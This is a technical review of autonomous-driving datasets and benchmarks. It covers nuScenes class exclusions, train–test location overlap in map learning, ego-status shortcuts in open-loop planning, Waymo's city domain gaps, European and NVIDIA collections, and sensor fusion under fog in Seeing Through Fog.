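The rain tag is a poor guide to bad weather. The team applied it to any scene with drops on the windscreen, even if the rain had stopped. The three detectors in the original tests scored 10% lower, 6% lower and 3% higher on these scenes than on the whole validation set. DualViewDistill's mAP was 58.0% on rainy scenes and 51.5% on daytime scenes. Rain is unlikely to make objects easier to find, so the rainy scenes are probably easier in other ways.

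### Classes that the benchmark leaves out

The nuScenes detection benchmark scores only ten of the 23 annotated classes. Caesar and colleagues merged similar classes and removed those with fewer than 10,000 annotations. They combined adults, children, construction workers and police officers into one pedestrian class, and two types of bus into one bus class. The benchmark leaves out nine classes: animals, debris, ambulances, police vehicles, wheelchairs, strollers, personal mobility devices, bicycle racks, and objects that people push or pull.

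This partly undoes the scene selection, which favoured ambulances and animals. The labels are still in the dataset, so researchers can train on them or write a different test, but missing every wheelchair doesn't lower a detector's leaderboard score. If the scoring treats a dropped object as absent, a detector that draws a truck box around an ambulance gets a false positive, much as it would for finding a motorbike in TME Motorway.

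The cut-off made statistical sense. Each scene has 40 annotated frames, so 10,000 annotations could come from as few as 250 different objects, and a class with far fewer would give a very erratic score. The ten classes are still in use, and the best camera detectors listed in *Bridging Perspectives* now exceed 63% mAP on them, about double the figure for MonoDIS. That score doesn't measure how well the detectors find objects in the excluded classes, such as strollers.

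The closest evidence comes from Argoverse 2, whose benchmark has 26 classes, including dogs, strollers and wheelchairs. DualViewDistill scored 40.6% mAP within 50 m on Argoverse 2, compared with 58.8% on nuScenes with the same type of image network. Rarer classes probably account for some of the difference, but the cities, cameras and image sizes differ too. An average over 26 classes is also a poor guide to performance on any one of them.

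### Roads the model has already seen

Each nuScenes scene belongs to only one set, but scenes in different sets often show the same street. This overlap matters less for object detection because the traffic has usually changed between visits, although roadwork barriers, one of the ten classes, may well have stayed in place. It matters a great deal for online mapping, in which a model draws the lane lines, road edges and crossings around the car from its sensors, without a stored map.

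*Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023), by researchers at Chalmers University of Technology and the company Zenseact, measured how much the training and evaluation locations overlap. In nuScenes, 79% of validation frames and 86% of test frames lie within 5 m of a training frame. A model can score well on these frames by reproducing the map it learned for that place, which doesn't help on an unfamiliar road. For Argoverse 2, which covers a larger area, the figures are 45% and 42%.

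The researchers then divided both datasets by location. In their "near" split, training and test frames come from the same cities but different streets, and only about 1% of nuScenes test frames are within 5 m of a training frame. They kept the proportions of weather, time of day and type of neighbourhood similar, so that location would be the main change. They retrained and retested several mapping models on this split.

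The mAP of MapTRv2, the best camera model on nuScenes, fell from 72.7% to 26.2%. (For maps, mAP matches predicted lines to true lines by the distance between them.) On Argoverse 2, the model's mAP fell only from 65.3% to 55.2%. Adding lidar did not prevent the drop.

Two other findings point to memorisation, though new streets may also be harder. A model trained on the original split correctly drew a side road that was not visible in any camera image. Training MapTRv2 on four times as many frames from the same drives raised its score by up to 24.9 points on the original nuScenes split, but by at most 0.7 on the near split. The extra frames mostly helped the model remember streets in the training set.

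A stricter "far" split tests on districts or cities absent from training. MapTRv2 averaged 21.4% on nuScenes and 45.5% on Argoverse 2. The ranking of the models stayed largely the same on the new splits, so earlier comparisons between them still have some value. But some conclusions about design changed. Training the model to estimate depth as well had seemed to help on the original nuScenes split, but it made no significant difference on the near split.

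### Planning without looking

Researchers also use nuScenes to test planners, which choose the car's path. In an open-loop test, the planner gets a recorded scene and predicts where the car will go over the next three seconds. Researchers then measure the distance between the predicted path and the human driver's, and the share of predicted paths that would hit something. The planner never controls the car, so its mistakes don't accumulate.

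Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, showed that a planner may do well on such a test without sensor data. Their small neural network received the car's past path and motion but no camera or lidar data. It performed about as well as planners that used the sensors, and its average distance error was about 20% lower.

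The past path was a questionable input because a human driver had produced it. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) removed it. Their network, Ego-MLP, receives only the car's ego status (its speed, acceleration and yaw angle) and a command such as "turn left". They compared it with two well-known camera-based planners, UniAD and VAD, and with a rule that continues straight ahead at the current speed. The results are averages over horizons of one, two and three seconds.

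| Planner | Cameras | Ego status | Distance error | Collisions | Crosses road edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | Yes | No | 1.03 m | 0.77% | 1.93% |
| UniAD | Yes | Yes | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD | Yes | No | 1.25 m | 1.09% | 3.82% |
| VAD | Yes | Yes | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| Straight ahead | No | Speed only | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |
| Ego-MLP | No | Yes | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |

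Ego-MLP has the smallest distance error in the table, and even the straight-ahead rule beats both camera planners when they lack ego status. The main reason is that the car drives straight in 73.9% of the nuScenes data. Picking scenes for busy junctions and unusual objects evidently doesn't guarantee that the recording car has to make unusual maneuvers.

The straight-ahead rule's error gives an idea of how gentle the driving is. If a car accelerates at a constant rate a, a prediction of constant speed is wrong by ½at² after t seconds. The rule's average error at three seconds was 1.33 m, which corresponds to an acceleration of about 0.3 m/s², less than a tenth of the deceleration in firm braking.

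Li and colleagues also altered VAD's inputs. Replacing every camera image with a blank one eliminated its object detection but raised the distance error only from 0.37 m to 0.46 m. Halving the speed it received, with the images intact, raised the error to 3.19 m. They describe the effect of the blank images as minor, which is true of the distance error, but collisions rose from 0.33% to 0.54%, so the cameras were contributing something to safety.

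Perception matters more in some situations than the averages suggest. When the team trained its own simple planner to recognise the map as well, the planner's collision rate fell from 2.25% to 0.78% on turns but rose from 0.40% to 0.91% on straight roads. Turns make up only 13% of the test scenes, so the overall collision rate rose, and a developer who looked only at that figure would have rejected the change.

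The table's last column shows an additional measure that Li and colleagues proposed, the share of planned paths that cross a road edge. Ego-MLP does worse on it than UniAD and VAD with ego status, as it should, because it can't see the road. The measure also revealed a flaw in UniAD's optional final step, which adjusts the path to avoid other road users. That step lowered collisions from 0.62% to 0.51% but raised road-edge crossings from 1.72% to 7.83%. The measure's weakness is that a planner can do well by hardly moving. When VAD received a speed of zero, it planned to stay almost still, and only 1.23% of its paths crossed the road edge.

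In a closed-loop test, the planner drives in a simulator, which avoids some of these problems. *DriveMLP* (2026) reports such tests on nuPlan, with and without ego status. For two planners trained to imitate recorded driving, adding ego status lowered the score, from 54.9 to 53.6 for a simple network and from 61.3 to 54.8 for a more complex one. When the simple network learned by driving in the simulator instead, adding ego status raised its score from 78.8 to 90.4.

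Knowing the car's own speed is therefore useful. The problem seems to come from imitation learning, in which a planner can learn to predict the human driver's next move from the current speed without learning why the driver chose it. Li and colleagues point out that closed-loop tests introduce another domain gap, because simulated traffic and sensor data differ from the real thing.

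## Waymo Open Dataset and later collections across many cities and countries

The first release of the Waymo Open Dataset contains 6.4 hours of driving, about as much as the 5.5 hours in nuScenes, but covers a much larger area. A fleet of Waymo's self-driving cars recorded its 1,150 scenes, each 20 seconds long, in San Francisco, Phoenix and Mountain View. *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* does not give the number of cars. About a tenth of the training and validation scenes were recorded at night.

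Each car had five lidars and five cameras, and the release includes no radar data. One lidar scans from the roof, and four at the front, rear and sides cover the ground close to the car. Together they return about 177,000 points per frame, compared with 34,000 in nuScenes. Waymo limited the released data to a range of 75 m for the roof lidar and 20 m for the others. The cameras each have a 50.4° field of view and point 45° apart, so together they cover about 230°. No camera faces backwards, so a car coming up from behind appears only in the lidar data.

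Annotators labelled vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and signs. The 12 million 3D boxes cover only about 113,000 different objects, because most objects have a box in every frame for several seconds. Only 620 of the objects are cyclists.

Waymo took its 150 test scenes from areas it kept out of the training set. This avoids much of the overlap in nuScenes, where most test frames show streets that also appear in the training set.

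### Area as a measure of diversity

Waymo's researchers compared the geographic coverage of datasets by drawing a disc around every position of the recording car and measuring the total area covered, counting overlaps once. Their dataset covers 76 km² by this measure, with 40 km² in Phoenix and 36 km² in the other two cities combined. They report 5 km² for nuScenes.

A car that drives a straight road of length L, with discs of radius r, covers

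A = 2rL + πr².

With a radius of 75 m, a 10 km drive covers 1.5 km² plus 0.02 km² for the rounded ends. Ten such drives add up to 100 km of driving, but the area depends on where they take place:

| Ten drives of 10 km each | Area covered |
|---|---|
| All on the same street | 1.5 km² |
| On ten parallel streets 100 m apart | 10.6 km² |
| On ten streets far apart | 15.2 km² |

The same formula shows that the nuScenes cars often retraced their routes. At about 90 m per scene, 1,000 scenes with no overlap would cover 31 km², six times the actual area.

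Area does not reflect differences in weather, season, road type or behaviour. A second visit to a street adds no area, even if the first was on a July morning and the second on a snowy night. Fast driving also inflates the figure. In 20 seconds at 100 km/h, a car covers 0.10 km² of what may be empty motorway, about three times as much as in a typical nuScenes scene at a busy junction. The discs also include ground that the sensors never recorded, such as the gardens behind a row of houses.

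### San Francisco and the suburbs

Waymo also tested whether a detector trained in one city works in another. It treated Phoenix and Mountain View as a single suburban area. It trained separate versions of the lidar detector PointPillars on scenes from San Francisco, from the suburbs and from both, then tested each version on validation scenes from each area.

The scores are average precision weighted by heading (APH), in which a correct detection counts in full if its heading is exact, half if it is 90° off and not at all if it points backwards. Ordinary AP counts a box around a pedestrian as correct even if it faces the wrong way. The scores are for Waymo's harder setting, LEVEL_2, which includes objects with as few as one laser point. A correct detection requires an IoU of at least 0.7 for vehicles and 0.5 for pedestrians.

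| Trained on | Vehicles, San Francisco | Vehicles, suburbs | Pedestrians, San Francisco | Pedestrians, suburbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 54.8 | 41.2 | 53.1 | 24.5 |
| Suburbs | 47.2 | 49.2 | 33.3 | 23.4 |
| Both | 55.9 | 50.8 | 50.7 | 31.3 |

Training on data from the other area lowered vehicle scores by 7.6 points in San Francisco and 8.0 in the suburbs. The amount of data can't explain the loss in the suburbs, because the San Francisco training set has more vehicle boxes (2.9 million against 1.9 million). This is good evidence of a domain gap within one country, with the same sensors and labelling rules throughout.

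The pedestrian scores are harder to interpret. On San Francisco's pedestrians, the detector trained on suburban data scored 19.8 points below the one trained on the city's data. But the suburban training set has only 210,000 pedestrian boxes and San Francisco's has 2 million, though the two sets have similar numbers of scenes.

Another Waymo experiment gives an idea of how much this shortage matters. Waymo trained the detector on a random tenth of all the training scenes, which would contain about 220,000 pedestrian boxes, and tested it on the main test set. It scored 27.8 for pedestrians, compared with 43.6 with all the training data. The score fell by 15.8 points with a tenth of the pedestrians, even though the mix of cities stayed the same. The comparison is rough, because the test scenes differ and a random tenth has fewer streets than the full suburban set. Still, most of the 19.8 points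 could be due to the number of pedestrians in the training data rather than the place.

The shortage also helps explain why more data did not help in San Francisco. Adding the suburbs nearly doubled the training scenes but added only about 10% more pedestrians. That explains the lack of a gain, but not the 2.4-point drop compared with training on San Francisco alone. If Waymo kept training length fixed, the detector would have trained on each San Francisco pedestrian about half as often. The suburban scenes may also have biased it toward predicting fewer pedestrians. Waymo gives a single score for each combination, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

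A detector trained only on San Francisco data was slightly better at detecting suburban pedestrians than one trained only on suburban data. Combining the large San Francisco set with the small suburban one added about 7 points. Ten local frames similarly improved detectors trained on KITTI.

All the pedestrian scores are low in the suburbs, but this may be because scenes there have fewer pedestrians, rather than because people there are harder to detect. A validation scene has about 4,900 pedestrian boxes in San Francisco and 900 in the suburbs. If a detector found 80% of the pedestrian boxes and drew 500 false boxes per scene in both places, its precision would be 0.89 in San Francisco and 0.59 in the suburbs.

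### Across Europe by car and truck

Later teams spread their recordings over more countries, more seasons or other kinds of vehicle.

| Dataset | Recording vehicles | Countries | Hours | Sensors | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, first release | A fleet of cars | 1 | 6.4 | 5 cameras, 5 lidars | Day, night, dawn |
| Zenseact Open Dataset | Several identical cars | 14 | 100,000 separate frames, plus 9.7 hours | 1 camera, 3 lidars | Night, rain, fog, snow |
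| MAN TruckScenes | One truck | 1 | 4.2 | 4 cameras, 6 lidars, 6 radars | Night, rain, fog, snow |
| KITScenes Multimodal | Robotaxi test platform | 1 | 11.8 | 9 cameras, 7 lidars, 3 radars | Summer to spring |
| NVIDIA PhysicalAI | Cars | 25 | 1,727 | 7 cameras, 1 lidar, radar in about half the clips | Day, night, varied weather |

*Zenseact Open Dataset* (Alibeigi, Ljungbergh and colleagues, 2023) describes two years of recording between northern Sweden and Italy. The dataset's headline figure of 14 countries applies only to its 100,000 frames, each a single front-camera image with two seconds of lidar scans. The 1,473 sequences of 20 seconds come from six countries and the 29 longer drives from two, so anyone who needs video gets much less geographical variety.

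Choosing frames from separate moments greatly reduces repetition. At the illustrative correlation of 0.9, Waymo's 230,000 annotated frames, 200 from each scene, are equivalent to about 1,300 independent ones. Zenseact's 100,000 frames must be equivalent to far more, although frames from the same drive still share the same weather. However, Zenseact's labels don't follow objects over time, so they can't be used to test tracking.

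The Zenseact cars drove at up to 133 km/h, and annotators labelled objects up to 245 m away. At 130 km/h, a car that takes one second to react and then brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 129 m to stop. Alibeigi and colleagues trained a lidar detector that had an mAP of 0.33 within 50 m but only 0.06 between 100 and 150 m.

Collecting data across a wider area also adds rare classes, but few examples of each. The annotators sorted traffic signs into 156 classes, including a polar bear warning. A simple classifier identified 93.4% of signs in the ten most common classes and 65.4% in the ten least common, even after the team dropped classes with fewer than ten signs in the validation set. The lidar detector had an AP below 10% for nearly half of the object classes.

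*Towards Safer Cities* (Kroth, Martinez and Peters, 2026) reports that 48 of the 191 datasets in the survey by Liu and colleagues come from Europe and 40 from the United States. But half of the European datasets are German.

*MAN TruckScenes* is also German and comes from a single test truck, yet it covers summer, autumn and winter on motorways, in logistics terminals and on city streets. Fent, Kuttenreich and colleagues (2024) picked its 747 scenes from more than 25 hours of driving. One vehicle can evidently record very varied conditions if its operators keep using it through the year.

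The truck adds a viewpoint that passenger cars lack. Its main lidars are more than 2 m above the ground, its cab moves relative to the chassis, and its trailer blocks a share of the rear view that varies as the truck turns. The first detection results were poor, with an mAP of 0.27 for lidar, 0.07 for radar and 0.02 for cameras. The test extended to 150 m, three times the usual nuScenes limit, and the camera detector used images shrunk to 800 by 320 pixels, so its low score doesn't show that cameras are nearly useless on a truck.

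KITTI's home institute also produced KITScenes Multimodal, which covers Karlsruhe, where KITTI was recorded, as well as Frankfurt and Sindelfingen. Schwarzkopf, Immel and colleagues recorded 339 km in these cities from summer 2025 to spring 2026 (*The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving*, 2026). They chose the cities for their different layouts. Karlsruhe has a planned 18th-century centre with radial streets, Frankfurt has a dense financial district, and Sindelfingen mixes suburbs and industry. The lidars reach beyond 400 m and return about 900,000 points per frame, three times as many as in any of the eight other datasets in the paper's comparison.

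The team also drew detailed maps of these cities, with traffic signs and lights assigned to the lanes they control. Schwarzkopf and colleagues trained MapTRv2 on the new data, and it reached an mAP of 8.2%, compared with 72.7% on the original nuScenes split. Most of the drop probably comes from the harder task, since the model had to draw 46 classes, many of them signs. The team is holding back the maps of a fourth city, Stuttgart, for future tests of how well a model does in a new city in the same region.

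### NVIDIA's 25 countries

By far the largest of these collections comes from the chip company NVIDIA. According to NVIDIA's *Which AV platforms are most commonly recommended* (2026), a promotional page, it contains 1,727 hours of data from more than 2,500 cities in 25 countries, split into 310,895 clips of 20 seconds. *CROWD* (2026), which introduced a worldwide dashcam dataset, lists the same number of hours but only 306,152 clips. NVIDIA's count fits the hours better, since 310,895 clips of 20 seconds add up to 1,727 hours.

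NVIDIA's *Physical-AI-AV (PAI) Dataset* lists seven cameras and one roof lidar, and its promotional page also lists radar for 163,850 clips, or 53% of the total. Users must accept a licence agreement on NVIDIA's download page to get the data.

Sources disagree about whether the dataset includes labels. Schwarzkopf and colleagues say it has no public annotations, and Kroth and colleagues found no object classes available when they wrote. But NVIDIA's documentation lists boxes around obstacles, so the company may have added them later. Researchers can train a model to imitate the car's path without checked labels, but they need them to measure how many pedestrians a detector misses.

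The average city contributes about 124 clips, or 41 minutes. That is enough to show what its roads look like, but it will include few of the city's unusual events. At an assumed 40 km/h, the whole collection covers about 69,000 km, so it has a 50% chance of including an event that happens once in 100,000 km and a 7% chance of including one that happens once in 1,000,000 km.

### Comparing the published areas

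Zenseact's frames cover 705 km², counting the area within 75 m of each frame's position. Alibeigi and colleagues describe this as nine times the area of Waymo's dataset. The true ratio may be larger, because Waymo's paper gives the radius as 75 m in one place but refers to "150-meter diluted" positions in another.

The formula for a single drive suggests that Waymo used a 150 m radius. With a 75 m radius, the 1,150 scenes would each need to span about 323 m of road to cover 76 km². The cars would have had to average 58 km/h, including stops at traffic lights, without passing near the same place twice. With a 150 m radius, Zenseact's frames cover 2,039 km², almost 27 times Waymo's area.

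TruckScenes also reports its coverage ambiguously, giving an area of 100 km² based on "150 m-diluted" positions without making clear whether 150 m is the radius or the diameter. If it were the diameter, the radius would be 75 m, and the truck would have had to average 139 km/h to cover that area. Germany's speed limit for heavy trucks is 80 km/h.

Other area figures are harder to reconcile. Fent and colleagues list 180 km² for aiMotive, which has 0.7 hours of driving in 176 scenes. Even at a constant 130 km/h, with a 150 m radius and no overlap, it could cover only about 40 km². Schwarzkopf and colleagues give 50 km² for KITScenes but calculated it with squares 200 m across instead of discs. Readers can use these areas to distinguish a dataset covering a few districts from one covering a continent, but not to rank datasets of similar size.

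### Testing in a country the model has not seen

Spreading the same number of frames across more cities should help because frames from the same city tend to be similar. Suppose a team has 100,000 frames, split evenly among cities, and two frames from the same city have a correlation of 0.05 in some property such as car size. Under the formula for clustered samples, the frames are equivalent to only 60 independent frames if they come from three cities, and about 34,000 if they come from 2,500. The correlation is illustrative, but even a weak one matters when each city supplies thousands of frames.

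A direct test would be to train one detector on frames from a single country and another on the same number of frames from several countries, then evaluate both on frames from a country in neither training set. Researchers could run this test with Zenseact's frames because they have country codes, but the paper that introduced them does not include such a test.

The closest result comes from *CityGen* (Qian, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which used the two cities in nuScenes. It trained models on Singapore alone or on both cities and tested them in Boston. In a third approach, a generator that had learned Boston's appearance from unlabelled images redrew the Singapore scenes to look like Boston, keeping the roads and vehicles in place. The models trained first on these generated images and then on the real Singapore data.

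| Trained on | Detection, mAP | Road layout, IoU | Planned path error | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 10.2 | 43.5 | 1.05 m | 0.44% |
| Singapore, with generated images | 13.1 | 50.8 | 0.98 m | 0.35% |
| Singapore and Boston | 16.5 | 76.0 | 0.87 m | 0.37% |

Training on Singapore alone lowered the detector's score by more than a third. But the comparison shows the value of local data rather than of more countries, because the better model had trained on Boston data. That model also had more than twice as many training samples, 28,130 against 12,435. Overlap between training and test streets in nuScenes probably explains part of the large drop in the road-layout score.

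The generated images closed almost half of the gap in detection without any labels from Boston. When Qian and colleagues generated them from descriptions of Singapore instead, the detection score was 11.2, so about a third of the gain came from extra images alone and the rest from making them look like Boston. Changing a scene's appearance can't supply Boston's road layouts or driving habits, which may explain why the images closed less than a quarter of the gap in the road-layout score.

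### Regions with mixed traffic

A dataset can cover many countries that are similar to one another. NVIDIA originally announced clips from the United States and two dozen European countries, which matches the total of 25 it now reports. The eight datasets that Alibeigi and colleagues compare come from Europe, the United States, Singapore and China, with none from South Asia, Africa or South America.

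The India Driving Dataset fills part of this gap, with about 10,000 labelled camera images from Indian roads. Its classes include auto-rickshaws and animals, and it labels the road separately from the drivable ground beside it because the edges of Indian roads are often unclear. Mapillary Vistas covers six continents, according to *CROWD*, but consists of 25,000 still images. Unlike the European and American collections, neither includes lidar, and still images can't show how drivers move through a junction that has no clear lanes.

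The Waymo experiment gives some idea of how a Western-trained detector would perform in such traffic. Having few examples of pedestrians appeared to hurt the detector more than being in the wrong city, and a detector trained in Phoenix would have no examples of auto-rickshaws. Adding data from another 20 European countries would not change that. The benefit in the statistical example also depends on the new place resembling those already in the dataset, which is reasonable to assume for Belgium but not for India.

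### Starting from the roads a vehicle will use

Kroth and colleagues propose planning a dataset from the operational design domain instead of recording widely and hoping for variety. Their example is a truck working in the German city of Darmstadt, with some attention to trams. The method has five steps:

1. List the situations the vehicle has to handle, such as tight turns, roundabouts and tram crossings.
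2. Break each one down into its elements, including the road layout, roadside structures, temporary changes, other road users, weather and the vehicle itself.
3. Find out which elements existing datasets already contain, by looking up their recorded positions in OpenStreetMap, a map that volunteers maintain.
4. Search the same map for places that would fill the gaps, and record there.
5. Check the new recordings against the list, and repeat until they cover it.

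The map search found 33 roundabouts open to trucks and 49 tram crossings within 10 km of the centre of Darmstadt. It also found junctions where both roads are about 2.5 m wide, slightly less than the legal maximum width for a European truck. Kroth and colleagues used the same method on nuScenes and TruckScenes and found only four roundabouts in the first and ten in the second.

They take this as evidence that Darmstadt offers much better coverage, but they are comparing roundabouts on a map with roundabouts that a vehicle has already driven through. Darmstadt does offer more places to record, but a single pass through each of the 33 roundabouts on a quiet morning would meet the target and might include no cyclists.

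The method works best for things that stay in one place. Kroth and colleagues rate the road network as very easy to plan for, but rate the behaviour of other road users and temporary changes such as roadworks as difficult. A team still has to capture these difficult cases by chance.

Few datasets label weather precisely, so Kroth and colleagues suggest using a recording's time and place to look up historical weather data from Open-Meteo. They warn that these records come from meteorological models and may not match the conditions around the vehicle. Rain can fall on one street but not the next, and a road can stay wet long after the rain stops. Even a rough lookup may be impossible for TruckScenes, because Fent and colleagues anonymised the timestamps to protect privacy, so users would have to rely on each scene's weather tag.

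## Seeing Through Fog and the failure of sensors in bad weather

An accurate weather tag is a poor guide to what a car's sensors could measure, because fog that hides a lorry from a lidar may hardly affect a radar. Researchers from Mercedes-Benz, Ulm University, Princeton University and the company Algolux built a dataset to address this problem. *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog* (Bijelic, Gruber et al., 2020) reports that, on this dataset, a camera-only detector did better in dense fog than several that combined a camera with lidar.

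### How fog weakens light

Fog droplets scatter light, and each metre of fog removes the same fraction of the remaining light. The share of light that travels a distance R without scattering is exp(−αR), where α is the attenuation coefficient. Visibility, V, is the distance at which the contrast of a dark object against the sky drops to 5%. Setting exp(−αV) = 0.05 gives α = ln(20)/V, or about 3/V. In a fog chamber with a visibility of 50 to 60 m, Bijelic and colleagues found an α of 0.05 to 0.06 per metre, which matches the formula.

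A camera in fog receives less light from the object and some extra light from the fog itself. If the object has brightness I₀ in clear air and the fog has brightness L, the camera records

I = I₀ exp(−αR) + L(1 − exp(−αR)).

The second term is the same for a pedestrian and the wall just behind, so the difference in their brightness shrinks by a factor of exp(−αR).

A lidar pulse crosses the fog twice, so its return is multiplied by exp(−2αR), where α is the fog's extinction coefficient and R is the distance to the object. This is in addition to the ordinary loss with distance, which for a large surface grows with the square of R. At a visibility of 50 m, an object 50 m away keeps 5% of its image contrast but only 0.25% of the lidar return it would give in clear air. At 25 m, the lidar return is 5% of its clear-air value.

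Fog also reflects part of a lidar pulse straight back, and the scanner can record the echo as an object. Bijelic and colleagues put the maximum range of lidar at about 25 m when visibility is 50 m, although their two scanners reach 100 m and 120 m in clear air. A stronger laser would help little, because doubling its power adds at most ln(2)/(2α) to the range, where α is the fog's attenuation coefficient, or about 6 m at this visibility.

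The camera's advantage is smaller at night, because light from the headlamps has to travel through the fog to an unlit pedestrian and back, just as a laser pulse does.

### Rain, snow, glare and darkness

Rain interferes with sensors largely by leaving drops on their surfaces. *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (Zhang, Carballo and colleagues, 2021) cites research in which ordinary rain hardly weakened a lidar beam as it travelled through the air, while drops on the scanner's window blocked 25 to 50% of the signal. A single drop on a camera lens can distort the image enough to make it useless.

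Snowflakes reflect laser pulses, so a lidar may record a cloud of false points around the car. Snow thrown up by the vehicle ahead can also leave gaps in the point cloud. Snow melts on a camera lens and may refreeze as an opaque layer. Snow on the road hides lane markings even from a camera that is working perfectly.

Low sun overexposes part of a camera image. Zhang and colleagues note that a very strong light can also leave a gap in the lidar data around the source. Darkness makes camera images noisy but hardly affects lidar or radar.

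### Why radar gets through

Droplets much smaller than a wave's wavelength scatter it very weakly. *A Multi-Modal Benchmark for Long-Range Depth Evaluation in Adverse Weather Conditions* describes a test chamber with fog droplets that measure 0.0075 mm, about eight times the wavelength of a typical lidar but only about a five-hundredth of the 4 mm wavelength of an automotive radar. The chamber's largest raindrops measure 1.4 mm, about a third of the radar wavelength, so heavy rain weakens radar more than fog does.

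Zhang and colleagues give an attenuation of about 10 decibels per kilometre for radar in heavy rain (25 mm an hour), and about 35 for lidar when visibility is below 500 m. The signal travels 200 m to reach an object 100 m away and return, so these rates would leave 63% of the radar signal and 20% of the lidar signal. Dense fog attenuates lidar far more, by about 260 decibels per kilometre at a visibility of 50 m (α = 0.06 per metre).

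The long wavelength also limits how much detail radar can provide. The narrowest angle a radar can resolve is roughly its wavelength divided by the width of its antenna. *K-Radar* (Paek, Kong and Wijaya, 2022) describes a vehicle whose radar resolves 1°, or 1.7 m at a distance of 100 m, about the width of a car. The vehicle's lidars take a measurement every 0.18°, or 31 cm at that distance. A radar with a 4 mm wavelength would need an antenna about 1.3 m wide to match them.

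Most automotive radars reduce their measurements to a short list of strong reflections. Paek and colleagues report that the best lidar detector on nuScenes at the time had an mAP of 69.7%, while the best radar-only detector had 4.9%.

### 10,000 km in winter

Bijelic and colleagues drove about 10,000 km through Germany, Sweden, Denmark and Finland on two two-week trips, in February and December 2019. They report 1.4 million frames at ten per second, which is 39 hours of recording. Driving the whole distance in that time would require an average speed of 257 km/h, so the frames must come from only part of the driving.

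The car carried two lidars, a radar, a stereo pair of colour cameras and a far-infrared camera, which records heat. A weather station measured temperature, wind and humidity, and another sensor measured road friction. The most unusual sensor was a gated camera, which sends out an infrared flash and opens its shutter after a set delay. Light takes 333 nanoseconds to travel 50 m and back, so opening the shutter after that delay keeps out light reflected by fog less than 50 m away.

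The labelled data in Seeing Through Fog include about 5,500 frames in clear weather, 1,000 in light fog (visibility below 1 km), 1,000 in dense fog (visibility below 100 m) and 4,000 in snow or rain. Bad weather makes up just over half of these frames, compared with about a third of an earlier sample taken at regular intervals, because the team added frames from bad-weather recordings. The team also labelled 1,500 frames from a fog chamber with visibilities of 30, 40 and 50 m.

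Some conditions are still very rare. The dense-fog frames contain 1,841 labelled cars but only 47 cyclists, and just 34 frames in the dataset have a sun-glare tag. Sensor failure, including sensors covered in snow or dirt, made about 8% of the regular sample unusable. Leaving out these frames made labelling practical but also removed some of the worst winter conditions from the test.

An ordinary recording campaign would record little fog. Bijelic and colleagues cite an estimate that thick fog occurs in 0.01% of typical driving in North America. At that rate, 10,000 km of driving would include about 1 km in thick fog.

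### Learning which sensor to use

Developers therefore have little bad-weather data to train on. In clear weather, a car that appears in the image usually appears in the lidar data too, so a fusion model trained on such data can learn to rely on both sensors detecting it. In fog, the lidar may return no points from a car that is clearly visible in the image, and the model may treat the missing points as evidence that the road is empty.

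Bijelic and colleagues tried to solve this without training on bad weather. Their network has separate branches for a colour camera, the gated camera, a lidar and the radar. It converts all the data to the camera's view, so a given pixel refers to the same direction in every branch. The branches exchange information at several stages instead of only at the end.

The network also receives a measure of how much information each part of each sensor's data contains. For a patch of 16 by 16 pixels, this is the entropy

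H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of pixels with value i. A uniformly grey patch has an entropy of 0, and a patch split evenly between two values has an entropy of 1. The network turns these values into weights between 0 and 1 and multiplies each sensor's features by them. During training, the team also switched off sensors at random, so that the network could not depend on any one of them.

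Entropy is only a rough guide to reliability, because a clean white van has little entropy, while an image full of snowflakes or electronic noise may have a lot.

### Results by sensor and weather

The team trained the detectors only on clear-weather data and tested them on recordings from other places. The table gives AP for cars at moderate difficulty, as a percentage.

| Sensors and method | Clear | Light fog | Dense fog | Snow or rain |
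|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 75.8 | 78.5 | 78.3 | 74.4 |
| Gated camera | 62.0 | 69.6 | 66.8 | 61.3 |
| Lidar | 57.3 | 54.8 | 25.2 | 52.3 |
| Radar | 8.5 | 13.2 | 13.6 | 11.0 |
| Camera and lidar (AVOD) | 58.7 | 52.5 | 26.3 | 51.9 |
| All four, combined at the end | 78.0 | 78.7 | 68.5 | 75.3 |
| All four, combined throughout | 80.3 | 81.1 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
| All four, with entropy weights | 85.6 | 88.0 | 81.5 | 83.7 |

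In dense fog, the lidar detector lost more than half its score, and AVOD, an existing fusion detector, fell almost as far. Combining all four sensors at the end scored nearly 10 points lower than using the camera alone. Only the network with entropy weights beat the camera in dense fog, and its lead was 3.2 points, compared with more than 9 in the other conditions. On the easiest cars in dense fog, the two were about level, with 87.9 for the camera and 87.7 for the network.

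The entropy weights raised the score by 4.2 points in dense fog and by 5.3 points in clear weather, so they help, but not especially in fog. Removing the lidar improved the score in dense fog by about 6%, which shows that the network hadn't fully learned to ignore a failing lidar.

Surprisingly, the camera scores higher in dense fog than in clear weather. Bijelic and colleagues point out that bad-weather scenes may be simpler, with fewer vehicles hiding one another. The labels probably also raise the camera's score, because annotators may have missed cars that fog hid from both the camera and the lidar.

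The test also uses 2D bounding boxes in the camera image, so a detector gets no credit for measuring how far away a car is, which is lidar's main strength. The results therefore don't show that a car could drive safely in dense fog with a camera alone.

### Training on simulated fog

If real fog is rare, a developer can add artificial fog to clear recordings. For images, the usual method applies the brightness equation above to every pixel, using its measured distance. For lidar, Bijelic and colleagues weakened the returns, removed points too far away to detect in the fog, and added false points where the fog would reflect the pulse. They left the radar data unchanged.

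They then trained their detectors further on this data and tested them on real weather. The table shows AP for cars at moderate difficulty before and after the extra training.

| Detector | Clear | Light fog | Dense fog | Snow or rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four sensors, entropy weights | 85.6 → 83.9 | 88.0 → 86.3 | 81.5 → 84.7 | 83.7 → 82.6 |
| Camera | 75.8 → 75.3 | 78.5 → 78.1 | 78.3 → 79.0 | 74.4 → 73.8 |
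| Lidar | 57.3 → 50.0 | 54.8 → 45.6 | 25.2 → 26.1 | 52.3 → 44.3 |

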